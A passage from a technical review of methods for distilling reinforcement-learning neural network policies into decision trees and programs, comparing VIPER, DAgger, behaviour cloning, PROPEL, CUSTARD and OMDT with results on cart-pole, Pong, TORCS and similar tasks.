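At a perfect score on Pong, the VIPER tree is about a tenth the size of the DAgger tree, and at 20 points it is about 1/27 the size. Both algorithms query the network on the student's states, so the difference should come from the weights, and Bastani and colleagues think the likely reason is that VIPER prioritizes critical states. Pong suits VIPER because most paddle movements hardly matter while the ball is far away and a few decide the point. However, comparing tree sizes exaggerates differences, because adding one level of depth can nearly double the number of nodes. A small advantage in return at each depth can therefore become a large difference in size.

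Their other results provide less evidence about weighting. The three-node cart-pole tree and a 31-node tree that scored a perfect 250 in a simplified Pong both had policy-gradient teachers, so the weights came from log π, and neither tree was compared with DAgger. The cart-pole tree was compared with fitted Q iteration, which trains trees from reward without a teacher and reached only 104.3 out of 200 after 200,000 episodes.

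The half-cheetah tree had almost 10,000 nodes and nearly matched the network it copied. That network was a PPO teacher with continuous actions, and Bastani and colleagues do not explain what the minimum over actions means in that case. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) treats VIPER as inapplicable to such tasks. The half-cheetah result is evidence that large trees can copy a running robot's controller, but not that weighting helps them do so.

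### Later comparisons with plain DAgger

Later tests have mostly found a much smaller benefit. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues found in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that trees of equal size performed about equally well with and without weights, including on the original Atari version of Pong. This contradicts the 2018 result, and they offer three possible explanations: poorly estimated Q-values, their use of oblique tests, and their limit on leaves instead of depth. The first seems especially relevant because their Atari teachers were PPO networks, so the weights on Pong were log-probabilities, whereas the 2018 teacher had a real Q-function. Their experiment is therefore better evidence against weighting by confidence than against weighting by cost.

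*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* compared VIPER with an unweighted DAgger-style method at fixed depths, over 25 trials. On the 500-step version of cart-pole, VIPER earned 457 at depth 5 and 480 at depth 8, against 446 and 476 without weights. On a second control task, weights improved the return at depth 5 from −97 to −77 and made no difference at depth 8. On a third, they made results slightly worse at both depths. The thesis *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) repeats the comparison and adds five small grid worlds. The two methods differed by more than 0.01 in only one of the ten combinations of grid world and depth, where VIPER scored 0.651 and the unweighted method 0.583. The thesis also notes that VIPER's perfect cart-pole score came from the easier 200-step version, and cites Vos and Verwer, who measured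 a mean of only 367 for VIPER on the longer version.

The most favourable recent evidence comes from Kohler and colleagues' larger 2025 study, where Q-DAgger was the best of three methods on Atari games described by object positions. Its students still fell well short of the networks. This part of the study covers only about 400 students and, like the rest, pools trees with other kinds of student. By contrast, *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021) searched over VIPER's settings on a cleaning task for a simulated robot and got the best result with the weights switched off.

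These comparisons support weighting queries when some mistakes do much more harm than others and the network estimates that harm well, but they don't show that weighting will shrink every tree tenfold.

The need for a Q-function can also force the user to choose a weaker teacher on tasks where policy-gradient methods work better than Q-learning. In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), VIPER did well on tasks where Q-learning had produced a good network, but fell behind a direct tree-training method on tasks that favoured policy gradients. The cleaning-robot experiment used PPO teachers because they performed much better than Q-learning ones.

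### Scoring every action

VIPER gives each state one weight and trains the tree to match one action there, so a nearly harmless mistake in a state counts as much as the worst one. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) removes the matching altogether. For each action a, its method sums V(s) − Q(s, a) over the states in a leaf, then assigns the leaf the action with the lowest total. In the corridor, stepping right at cell −8 would add nothing to that action's total, because it loses no value.

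The criterion comes from policy optimization, where it uses data collected by an old policy to estimate how much a new policy would improve on it. Li and colleagues treat the network as the old policy and the tree as the new one, which gives a discounted form of the shortfall identity. They replace the average over the tree's states with an average over the network's, so the tree needs no episodes of its own. This is safe only while the tree stays close to the network. For small trees, they add a penalty α for every state in which the tree's action differs from the network's. They call the version without the penalty Dpic and the version with it Dpic^R.

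Weighting by cost also requires a different way of choosing tests. Suppose that, over all the states in a node, going left would cost 10 in total and going right 30, so the node chooses left. A test splits the states into two groups. Going left costs 4 in the first group and 6 in the second, while going right costs 6 and 24. Left is still cheaper in both groups, so the total cost remains 4 + 6 = 10 and the test appears worthless. A greedy learner would have to pick arbitrarily among tests that leave the choice unchanged like this. Li and colleagues instead measure the entropy of each action's share of the cost, which falls when a test makes the costs more lopsided within the groups. Here it falls from 0.81 to 0.78 bits, so the test gets some credit for setting up later tests.

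They compared the methods on three classic control tasks, with six size limits, ten runs per setting and a Q-learning teacher. All methods in this comparison trained on the teacher's runs only. On the 200-step cart-pole, where the teacher earned 200, the returns were:

| Size limit (nodes) | Cloning | VIPER's weights | Dpic | Dpic^R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175.7 | 171.7 | 17.8 | 175.7 |
| 7 | 167.8 | 181.2 | 112.5 | 194.0 |
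| 15 | 176.9 | 179.2 | 168.3 | 192.0 |
| 31 | 190.0 | 168.6 | 199.2 | 194.7 |
| 63 | 190.8 | 167.5 | 171.1 | 186.9 |

Without the penalty, a three-node tree failed almost at once. It minimized the cost of its actions in the states the network visited, but then reached other states, where its actions had never been scored. With the penalty, the method beat VIPER's weights in 16 of the 18 combinations of task and size, but it beat plain cloning in only 11. Li and colleagues also chose α by the returns it produced, which gave their method an advantage.

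VIPER's weights did worse than plain cloning in 13 of the 18 combinations, tied in two and did better in three, even though this teacher had real Q-values. One likely reason is that sampling by weight discards many ordinary states without adding the critical ones that only the student's own mistakes would produce. Weighting only changes how often states already in the data are sampled, so it can't replace running the student.

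On Pong, Li and colleagues limited all trees to a size of 80. Standard VIPER scored 21 points, but only −7.6 when it trained without the tree's own episodes. Dpic with VIPER's sampling performed about as well as standard VIPER, even though it trained only on the teacher's episodes. Its tree also visited states much more like the network's. The maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that is zero when they are identical, was 0.087 for this tree and 0.345 for VIPER's. That difference matters for a surrogate, even though the scores are about equal.

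Two harder tasks, each with about 200 input variables, gave less clear results. In a commercial fighting game, Dpic^R averaged 195.2, cloning 187.7 and the network 194.2, with spreads of 12 to 19. In a driving simulator, the corresponding averages were 16.0, 15.4 and 16.6, with spreads of 6 to 7. The driving network was trained with PPO, so Li and colleagues derived its costs from action probabilities, which makes these costs equivalent to log π.

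### When other agents' trees change the states

With several agents, the loss from an action also depends on what the others do. In the physical deception game, two defenders have to cover two targets, one of which is real. An adversary tries to reach the real one but does not know which it is. Going to the first target is right for a defender if its partner goes to the second, but a mistake if its partner also goes to the first.

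*MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends VIPER to multi-agent games in two ways. The simpler method, IVIPER, extracts one tree at a time while the other agents keep their networks. It weights each query by the cost of the agent's worst action, assuming the others act as their networks would. This works if only one agent will use a tree. If all of them will, each tree has trained alongside networks but must play alongside other small trees. As in behaviour cloning, it then reaches states that were never in its training data, here because of its partners' mistakes.

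MAVIPER trains the trees together. It differs from IVIPER in three respects:

- All the trees control their agents while the algorithm collects data, so the states reflect everyone's mistakes.
- The weight for an agent averages the cost of its worst action over the possible actions of its partners, instead of assuming that they follow their networks.
- The trees grow in turn, one level at a time. Before choosing a test, the algorithm predicts what each finished tree would do in each state, using a temporary tree fitted to the data at the current node. It drops states in which too few agents would act correctly, because one correct action is of little use if the partners get theirs wrong.

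Milani and colleagues tested the trees in three simulated games with episodes of 25 steps, limiting depth to 6 and repeating each extraction ten times. A further test, at depth 4, matched the trees against different opponents. Against opponents controlled by the original networks, the results were:

| Agents | MAVIPER | IVIPER | Cloned trees | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two defenders, success rate | 76% | 32% | 26% | 90% |
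| Two predators, catches per episode | 1.37 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 2.54 |

The importance of each input variable suggests why the defenders differ so much. MAVIPER's two trees mostly relied on the positions of different targets, while both of IVIPER's relied mainly on the position of the real target. Two defenders that head for the same target leave the other uncovered and reveal which target is real.

The advantage disappeared where coordination was unnecessary. The adversary in physical deception acts alone, and it succeeded against neural-network defenders in 46% of episodes using a cloned tree, 43% using IVIPER's tree and 40% using MAVIPER's. The comparison also depends on the measure, since the three kinds of defender team performed similarly at depth 6 when judged by the game's reward instead of success. This is partly because the reward also depends on how badly the adversary plays.

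Milani and colleagues also removed MAVIPER's changes one at a time. The prediction step and the new weights each contributed to the defenders' performance, particularly when both defenders used trees. But they compared the new weights only with IVIPER's, not with a version that had no weights. Their cloned trees lacked both weights and on-policy querying, so the large gap between 26% and 76% does not isolate the effect of weighting.

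## The case for training on the network's own runs

DAgger, VIPER and program search all run the student during training, mainly because of the quadratic bound on behaviour cloning, T²ε. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that cloning can do much better than this bound suggests. They consider a deterministic teacher, a student that applies one rule throughout the episode, and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. If the teacher lies in the class of allowed students, cloning has a shortfall on the order of

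T × log|Π| / n,

where Π is the class of allowed students, |Π| is the number of students in it, and n is the number of recorded episodes. Doubling the horizon then doubles the possible shortfall instead of quadrupling it. If this result carried over to trees, much of the argument for running the student would disappear.

### Counting episodes instead of steps

The proof looks at whole episodes. Suppose the chosen student agrees with the network at every step of all n recorded episodes. A student that would disagree with the network at least once in a share p of the network's episodes has a chance of only (1 − p)^n of passing this test, which is at most e^(−pn). There are |Π| students, so the chance that any student this bad passes is at most |Π|e^(−pn). Setting this to a small number δ and solving for p gives

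p = (log|Π| + log(1/δ)) / n.

With probability 1 − δ, the chosen student therefore disagrees with the network in at most a fraction p of new episodes. In the rest, it takes the same actions as the network and gets the same reward. A disagreement reduces an episode's reward by at most T, so the shortfall is at most Tp.

The older argument has an extra factor of T because it starts from the error rate per step, ε, and multiplies it by T². Each episode contains T labels, but all its steps may repeat the same information, so n episodes only guarantee that ε is at most about log|Π|/n. This gives a bound of about T² log|Π|/n.

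Each half of the older argument can be tight, but not both in the same problem. With T = 100, a student might disagree with the network in 5% of the network's episodes. If each of those episodes contains a single disagreement, ε is 0.0005 and T²ε is 5. If the student is wrong at every step of those episodes, ε is 0.05 and T²ε is 500. The actual shortfall is at most 5 in both cases, because the student copies the network perfectly in the other 95% of episodes.

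This short proof assumes a student that fits the data perfectly. The main theorem also covers students that output a probability for each action. Foster and colleagues train these with the logarithmic loss, which adds up −log(probability of the network's action) over all recorded steps. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the student with the lowest loss is the most likely to reproduce the recorded episodes in full. For example, a student that gives the network's action a probability of 0.99 at each of 100 steps would reproduce the whole episode only 37% of the time. The theorem bounds the shortfall by 8T log(2|Π|/δ)/n. If training is imperfect, an excess of ε in the loss per episode adds only about Tε to the shortfall.

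### What querying can add to the guarantee

In the same terms, the best guarantee Foster and colleagues know of for DAgger is on the order of uT log|Π|/n, where u is the recovery cost. This improves on cloning only if u is well below 1, meaning that even the worst wrong action loses much less than one step's reward. In cart-pole, where u can be close to T, DAgger's guarantee is much worse than cloning's.

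Foster and colleagues also prove that no querying method beats cloning for every class. For any n and T, they construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies. Every method, with or without querying, has an expected shortfall of at least a constant times T/n on this problem, even though u is only 1.

This can happen when a starting state is rare. Suppose each episode has a 1/n chance of starting in a special state and staying there, and the two candidates differ only in what they do in that state. With probability (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 37%, the state never occurs in n training episodes. The learner then has to guess, and a wrong guess adds a loss of 1 at every step of any episode that starts there. Running the student doesn't help, because its actions can't make the state more common.

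However, Foster and colleagues allow queries only in states that an episode reaches. Someone distilling a network can also query it in states that no episode has reached, and the lower bound does not cover those queries.

The result requires the student to use the same rule throughout the episode. If the student could use a different rule at each step, log|Π| would grow with T and cloning's bound would become quadratic in T again. Ordinary trees and the racing programs meet this condition. A teacher that samples its actions is more of a problem, because the bound then shrinks only as 1/√n. PPO networks normally sample their actions, but one can record them with the randomness turned off, as Foster and colleagues did in their PPO experiments.

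### When the student is a tree

The requirement that the student's class contain the teacher is much harder to meet when the student is a tree. Foster and colleagues met it in their experiments by giving the student the teacher's architecture with new random weights. They cloned networks for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and for the Atari game BeamRider, with episodes of 50 to 500 steps. They scaled the rewards so that the teacher's average return was 1 at every length. As episodes got longer, the student's shortfall hardly changed on Walker2d and shrank on BeamRider. The shortfall grew on a task of closing brackets in the right order. They attribute this to longer sequences needing a more complex policy. These experiments are evidence that cloning can cope with long episodes, but they did not include DAgger, so they did not test whether querying would have helped.

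A tree cannot share a network's architecture, so it can match its teacher exactly only if the teacher's behaviour happens to be simple. In a 2024 study by Kohler and colleagues, the teacher was a hand-written rule for fertilizing maize that applied fixed amounts on three dates, and their tree reproduced its actions with 100% accuracy. But their neural network for the Atari game Pong switched actions partly along slanted lines, and across the Atari games no ordinary tree they tried came close to the network's score.

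Still, the short proof assumes only that the student matches the network at every recorded step; it doesn't use the requirement directly. An ordinary tree can always match the network this way if it has enough leaves and fine enough thresholds. But allowing larger trees makes the class of possible students larger, so training takes more data.

Suppose a cart-pole tree can choose among 100 thresholds for each of the four variables, which makes 400 possible tests. A complete tree with eight leaves contains seven tests, so there are at most 400⁷ × 2⁸ trees, and so log|Π| is about 47. If one of them matches the network on 1,000 recorded episodes, then with 95% confidence it disagrees with the network in at most 5% of new episodes, so its shortfall on the 500-step task is at most about 25. For a complete tree with 1,024 leaves, the same guarantee requires about 135,000 episodes.

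A network in a fast simulator can produce that many episodes, so growing a tree until it fits all the data is realistic if software will check the tree, but not if a person wants to read it. If a small tree gets a fraction ε of the recorded steps wrong, its shortfall can again be on the order of T²ε. A later section covers what Foster and colleagues prove about such misspecified students and about other benefits of interaction.

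### Disturbing the network's runs

Recordings of a good network contain few recoveries, but one can collect more without running the student by adding random noise to the network's actions. At each step, the system carries out the noisy action but stores the state with the network's original action. If the noise tips a cart-pole to four degrees, the next few stored pairs contain the pushes that bring it back.

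Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, use this method under the name "noisy oracle rollouts". Their task is a version of cart-pole in which the policy chooses a force between −3 and 3, and an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps. The teacher, a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, earned the full 1,000 in every test. They recorded it with Gaussian noise on its actions and put extra emphasis on the first moments of each episode. They then fitted a tree of depth 7 whose leaves each hold a fixed force. The tree also received an additional input,

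urgency = angle + K × angular velocity,

where K is a constant. A test on this input is a diagonal cut, which replaces a staircase of ordinary tests.

The tree balanced the pole for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test episodes. This is a good result, although 50 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. It is also unclear how much the noise contributed, because Al-Tamari and Kadour did not train a tree on undisturbed runs or with DAgger. The urgency input may have made the task easy enough for either method to succeed.

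The tree earned the same return as the network but moved the cart very differently. The network made small, smooth corrections, while the tree switched rapidly between pushing left and pushing right. Each leaf outputs a fixed force, so the force jumps whenever the state crosses from one leaf to another, which happens repeatedly near the balance point. Al-Tamari and Kadour warn that this rapid switching could wear out a real machine and suggest smoothing the tree's output with a filter. They list switching frequency as a measure but report no value for it. They also report that the pole swings between about −0.5 and 0.5 radians, which contradicts their statement that an episode ends at 0.209 radians.

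The chatter comes from the fixed forces in the tree's leaves, so it is a poor argument against training on the network's own runs. A DAgger tree with the same kind of leaves would probably chatter too.

A better objection is that noise may not resemble the student's mistakes. Random pushes tend to cancel out, while a tree that is wrong in some region often errs in the same direction every time. If each push shifts the pole by one unit and the shifts add up, 25 random pushes typically move it about 5 units, but 25 pushes in one direction move it 25 units. Stronger noise would reach states that far away, but it would also fill the data with states the student never reaches, and a small tree would have to use leaves on them.

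The ORCAID experiments come closest to testing this. Noisy variations of the network's states were enough for Pendulum but not for Swimmer, so noise may be enough for easy balancing tasks, including the one Al-Tamari and Kadour chose.

### Pruning a tree fitted to a large corpus

Another practical approach is to collect a lot of data from the network, fit a large tree and then prune it. Ringer and Tokic describe fitting their trees this way to a large corpus of the network's states and actions. But for the distillation step they cite Kohler and colleagues' 2024 method, which collects states from the student's own runs after the first round, so their trees may not be examples of teacher-only training.

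Ringer and Tokic measured how the return changed with the number of leaves under three ways of pruning:

- Depth pruning removes everything below a chosen level.
- Impurity pruning removes the tests below a node if nearly all the training labels at that node already agree.
- Adaptive constrained pruning runs the tree, counts how often it visits each node and removes the least visited nodes. It rejects a cut if the return falls too far.

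They did not measure the agreement rate or compare ways of collecting the training data. Before pruning, eight of the ten trees matched the network's return to within the spread of their own results, or beat it. The exceptions were HalfCheetah and Walker2d, where the tree earned 1,815 against the network's 3,917. On MountainCar, the tree never grew beyond 340 leaves, even with a limit of 2,048, presumably because it fitted all the training data. It earned −102 against the network's −101. This fits the idea that a tree large enough to match every recorded action will also perform well, but if some of the data came from the student's runs, the result does not test cloning alone.

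Adaptive constrained pruning did best on most tasks. It is also the only one of these methods that chooses its cuts by running the student, so the states the student visited were apparently useful even without further queries to the network. Its repeated checks on the return may explain its advantage just as well as its visit counts. Ringer and Tokic added those checks because some rarely visited nodes turned out to be crucial. In a cart-pole tree, these probably include the branches that handle a badly tilted pole.

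The results were also noisy. On a lunar-landing task with continuous controls, the average return fell from 236 with 1,024 leaves to 138 with 116 leaves, then rose to 206 with 32. The standard deviations at these sizes ranged from 91 to 164, so the averages give only a rough idea of how many leaves the task needs.

### Direct comparisons for trees and programs

Direct comparisons of cloning, DAgger and Q-DAgger with tree or program students appear to be rare. The largest is the 2025 study by Kohler and colleagues, but even this study compares all three methods only on classic control tasks:

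| Tasks | Cloning | DAgger | Q-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic control | yes | yes | yes |
| Simulated robots | yes | yes | no |
| Atari games with object positions | no | yes | yes |

Kohler and colleagues show DAgger's advantage over cloning only in a graph, which averages the results for trees, linear rules and small networks together. Readers therefore can't tell how large the advantage is for a tree of a given size.

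Separate averages would also help test the theory. A small network can usually copy another network better than a small tree can, so the requirement that the student can represent the teacher should come closer to holding for network students. If that requirement is what matters in practice, cloning should do only slightly worse than DAgger with network students, but much worse with small trees.

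Kohler and colleagues' 2024 study compares DAgger with Q-DAgger but leaves out cloning. The multi-agent experiments and the car-racing ablation include training on the teacher's runs, but they also change other things.

In Li and colleagues' Pong experiments, VIPER needed the tree's own episodes to play well, but scoring every action, combined with VIPER's sampling, worked about as well without them. At least on that task, better use of the teacher's data made up for the lack of episodes from the tree.

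None of these studies compares undisturbed network runs, noisy network runs and student runs for the same tree and the same number of steps. Such an experiment would take little compute on cart-pole or Swimmer and would show how much of DAgger's benefit comes from training on recoveries of any kind and how much from training on the states that the student's particular mistakes lead to.

### What training on the network's runs saves

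A network labels states so quickly that avoiding queries saves almost no time. Cloning and the simple version of DAgger even use the same number of network evaluations per stored state, because cloning uses the network's action to control the system and DAgger uses it as a label. In the 2024 measurements by Kohler and colleagues, a network took an average of 466 microseconds to choose an action. A standard run of their method gathers 100,000 states, so labelling them one at a time would take about 47 seconds. The whole extraction took a few minutes on a single processor, and running the simulator was the slowest part.

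Cloning also needs a simulator unless recordings of the network already exist. Without recordings, cloning avoids only the repeated fitting of the tree and the small amount of computation needed to choose the student's actions. Its advantage is much larger when someone has logs of a network controlling a real machine, but no simulator and no safe way to let an untested tree take over. Cloning from those logs may then be the only option. Noisy runs would not be a substitute, because they require either a simulator or deliberate disturbances to a working machine.

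Without a simulator, it is hard to test a cloned tree before deploying it. Anyone who can test the tree, as Al-Tamari and Kadour did for 50 episodes, can also store the states it visits, label them with the network and fit the tree again.

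## The case for changing the teacher or doing without one

Running the student, weighting its mistakes and adding noise all change which of the network's action labels a tree has to fit, but not the labels themselves. In *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021) built a small driving task where the problem lies in the labels.

PotholeWorld is a road 50 units long with three lanes. Each step moves the car forward by a random distance between 0.5 and 1, and the reward is the distance travelled. The reward is 10% lower in lane 1. Lanes 2 and 3 give the full reward, but every 1 to 2 units one of them has a pothole, which carries a penalty of 5. The policy observes only the car's position. A network can learn where every pothole is and weave between lanes 2 and 3 for a return of about 50, but a tree needs a great many thresholds to copy this.

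The best single-leaf tree stays in lane 1, for a return of about 45. But an ideal teacher never uses lane 1, so a tree trained to match its actions can't learn to use it. If that tree stays in lane 2, it hits about half of the roughly 33 potholes and its return is about −33.

Running the student makes no difference here. Every lane moves the car by the same random distances, so all policies have the same state distribution. VIPER's weights change how much a state counts but not its label, so they can't introduce lane 1 either. Li and colleagues' method might, because it scores every action, and choosing lane 1 reduces the reward very little.

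One can respond by changing the teacher until a small student can copy it, or by training the student on reward without any teacher.

### PROPEL

Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, took the first route with PROPEL. Instead of distilling a fixed network, as neurally directed program search does, PROPEL usually starts from a simple program and repeatedly builds a new teacher around it:

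1. Hold the program fixed and add a network's output to its own, so that the action is program(s) + λ × network(s), where λ is a small number.
2. Train the network on reward with a policy-gradient method, so that it learns to correct the program.
3. Use the mixture as the teacher in a DAgger loop, and search for a program that imitates it.
4. Start again from that program with a new network.

Suppose a racing program uses the same target engine speed everywhere, and training the network reveals that accelerating a little more on straights earns more reward. The next program can reproduce most of this improvement by raising its target on straights. A network trained on its own might instead learn a racing line that no short program can follow.

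Every cycle still includes on-policy querying, but it takes less work because the new mixture can label states that earlier programs reached, without rerunning those episodes.

Verma and colleagues prove that the average cost of the programs over many cycles approaches the cost of the best program in the language, up to a remainder. The remainder depends on how noisy and biased the gradient estimates are and on how imperfectly step 3 imitates the mixture. Imitation errors from different cycles don't accumulate. A small λ reduces the noise but adds some bias. Because the theorem compares the programs with the best program, not with a network, a performance gap between programs and networks doesn't weaken the guarantee.

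The theorem assumes that cost is convex in the policy, so the cost of averaging two policies' actions is never higher than the average of their costs. Driving breaks this assumption, because a car can avoid an obstacle by steering left or right but hits it if it averages the two. The noise can also grow exponentially with the horizon in the worst case. The theorem helps explain why the cycle might be stable, but it doesn't guarantee a good racing program.

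Verma and colleagues tested PROPEL on five TORCS tracks. The table gives the median lap time in seconds over 25 training runs, with the share of runs that crashed in brackets. A crash counts as an infinitely long lap, so "none" means that more than half the runs crashed.

| Driver | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written program | 312.92 (0%) | 322.59 (0%) | 244.19 (0%) | 340.29 (0%) | 402.89 (0%) |
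| Network | 78.82 (24%) | 89.71 (28%) | 101.06 (40%) | none (68%) | none (92%) |
| Neurally directed program search | 108.25 (24%) | 126.80 (28%) | 163.25 (40%) | none (68%) | none (92%) |
| VIPER | 83.60 (24%) | 87.53 (28%) | 110.57 (40%) | none (68%) | none (92%) |
| PROPEL with programs | 93.67 (4%) | 119.17 (4%) | 147.28 (12%) | 124.58 (16%) | 256.59 (16%) |
| PROPEL with trees | 78.33 (4%) | 79.39 (4%) | 109.83 (16%) | 118.80 (24%) | 236.01 (36%) |

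PROPEL beat the corresponding distillation method on every track, but it had a safer starting point: the hand-written program, which was slow and never crashed. VIPER and program search copied the network, and their crash rates equaled the network's on every track, so they apparently failed whenever their teacher did. When Verma and colleagues started PROPEL from such networks, it also failed on several tracks.

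The crashes also distort the lap times. On Aalborg, 10 of the 25 program searches crashed, so their median of 163.25 seconds is the third-slowest time among the 15 that finished. Much of PROPEL's advantage may therefore come from its starting program. But its lap times kept improving over successive cycles, which suggests that moving the teacher also helped.

PROPEL's programs also coped better with unfamiliar tracks. The median program finished a lap in 10 of the 20 pairings of a training track with a different test track, compared with 2 for the network. This may be because the programs drove more slowly. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (*Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, 2025) halved the weight on forward speed in the network's reward. Only 17 of their 45 networks learned to finish their training track, but most of those also finished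 the new ones. Changing the reward is a much simpler way to change a teacher, although the researchers did not test whether the cautious networks were easier to distil.

### A teacher that plans for its student

*Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize* (Inala, Bastani and colleagues, 2020) made ease of imitation part of the teacher's objective. The students are state machines, programs that switch between a few modes. For example, a program for leaving a tight parking space has one mode that drives forward and left until the car in front is close, and another that reverses to the right until the car behind is close. The program alternates between them until it can get out, and then a third mode straightens the car. Because the loop can repeat any number of times, the same program can handle spaces tighter than those it trained on.

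The teacher here is an optimizer instead of a neural network. It uses a model of the car's movement to plan a separate manoeuvre from each starting position, and it maximizes

λ × reward + log(probability that the student would produce the manoeuvre),

where λ sets how much the reward counts. Without the second term, the teacher might escape in a different way from every position, and no short program could fit all the manoeuvres. With it, the teacher prefers the successful manoeuvres that most resemble the student's. The student then refits to them, and the two steps repeat.

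Inala and colleagues illustrate this with an example that has two starting positions and a best possible reward of 0. The teacher's policy moved towards the student's without losing any reward, earning 0 from both positions in both rounds. The student's rewards improved from −0.30 and −0.36 to −0.15 and −0.04.

On six control tasks, this produced programs with at most four modes. On four of the tasks, the programs also succeeded in every test on harder versions. Optimizing the state machines directly on reward did badly even on the training versions, because the search got stuck in poor local solutions. This suggests that a teacher helps, but none of the comparisons used a fixed teacher, so they don't show how much adapting the teacher helps.

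Rajabpour and colleagues later ran the method 30 times on the parking task. Only two of the resulting programs solved all 100 test positions, and the average success rate was 16%. A Q-learning network averaged 18%, though none of its 15 runs solved every position. Inala and colleagues had reported the best of five runs, chosen by training performance. If 2 runs in 30 solve every position, a set of five would include such a run about 29% of the time, so picking the best of five probably doesn't fully explain the difference between the two sets of results.

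State machines also become harder to learn as they grow, because the number of ways to connect their modes rises exponentially. *Program Machine Policy* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2023) likewise describes the state-machine approach as good at long repetitive tasks but hard to extend to diverse and complex behaviour.

### Learning which questions to ask

The other route is to train the tree on reward from the start. Topin and colleagues do this with a method called CUSTARD, which turns the original task into a new one, an iterative bounding MDP. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of a task with states, actions and rewards.)

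In the new task, the agent sees only a lower and an upper bound for each state variable, not the state itself. At first these bounds span the variable's whole range. The agent can take an ordinary action or ask whether a variable exceeds some value. Asking incurs a small penalty and narrows one of that variable's bounds. An ordinary action moves the original task forward by one step and resets the bounds.

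In cart-pole, the agent might first check whether the pole's angular velocity is above zero. If so, the lower bound on that velocity rises to zero, and the agent pushes right. In the next state, it starts again with the widest bounds and makes the same check, because its policy depends only on the bounds. Each check is therefore an internal node of a tree, and each ordinary action is a leaf.

Any network can learn this policy. To extract the tree, one gives the network the widest bounds, records the question it outputs, and repeats the procedure for both possible answers until every branch ends in an ordinary action. The tree copies the network exactly, so the student and teacher are the same policy. The penalty on questions favours short trees, and one can also impose a maximum depth by forbidding questions after a certain number.

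CUSTARD and VIPER both came close to the maximum of 200 on cart-pole with trees of depth 2. In PrereqWorld, where the agent has to make items in the right order, both earned about −4, the best possible return, but CUSTARD's trees were shallower, with an average depth of 3.9 to 4.3 compared with 5.7 to 6.0 for VIPER's.

In PotholeWorld, CUSTARD earned more reward than VIPER at every depth limit that Topin and colleagues tried, with 50 runs for each. CUSTARD's shallow trees used lane 1, while VIPER's tried to weave. When the methods could choose the depth, the best version of CUSTARD earned 49.2 with an average depth of 9.7, and VIPER earned 46.3 with a similar depth of 9.2. But PotholeWorld has only one variable, and Topin and colleagues designed it so that pruning the best large tree does not give the best small one, so the result shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

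Learning through bounds also makes training harder. The agent has to learn both what to ask and how to act, and many different states look the same to it. Topin and colleagues help the agent during training with a second Q-function that sees the full state. *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs* (2023) examines these difficulties and shows that one can reformulate the search for a compact tree as a task in which the agent sees the whole state. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* describes the original approach as practical only for very simple tasks.

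### Finding the best small tree

If a task has few enough states to list them all, a solver can look for the best tree of a given size. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, describe the task and the tree in a single mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let x(s, a) be how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later steps counting slightly less. The solver maximizes

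Σ x(s, a) × reward(s, a), over all states and actions,

under these constraints:

- The policy leaves each state as often as it starts there or enters it, after discounting.
- Each internal node compares one variable with one threshold, and each leaf has one action.
- x(s, a) is zero unless the tree chooses a in s.

The values of x describe the tree's own state distribution. The solver chooses the tree and this distribution together, whereas DAgger has to run one tree after another to find out which states each visits. The solver also computes an upper limit on the return of any tree of that size, so it can sometimes prove that its tree is the best of that size.

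Vos and Verwer compared their method, OMDT, with VIPER on 13 small tasks. All trees had depth 3, so at most eight leaves, and each run could take up to two hours. VIPER's teacher was an optimal policy with exact Q-values, so neither a poor network nor badly estimated weights can explain the results. A score of 0 is the return of random actions and 1 is the return of an optimal policy with no size limit:

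| Task | States | VIPER | OMDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory management | 101 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen lake, 4 × 4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Tiger and antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

OMDT did better on eight of the 13 tasks, tied on three and did worse on two. Small trees were often good enough if the solver could find them. In a three-dimensional navigation task, an OMDT tree with seven tests earned the same return as an exact copy of an optimal policy, which needed 68 tests.

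Imitation can waste a tree's leaves, as it did in the large frozen lake environment, where an agent has to cross slippery ice without falling into holes. The optimal policy often visits the right side of the grid, so VIPER's tree used some of its leaves on that side, although an agent following the tree never went there. The tree then had too few leaves to avoid holes on the left. Vos and Verwer call this an inherent problem of imitation. However, VIPER keeps the states from its first round, when the teacher is in control, so discarding them might free some of the leaves.

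The XOR result has a different cause. The correct action depends on two tests that are useless separately, and greedy tree fitting fails in such cases. OMDT's perfect score shows that a tree of depth 3 can behave optimally, so the teacher was a reasonable target. A better tree learner inside VIPER might have solved this task without changing the teacher. OMDT changes both the objective and the fitting algorithm, so its overall advantage can't be credited to either alone.

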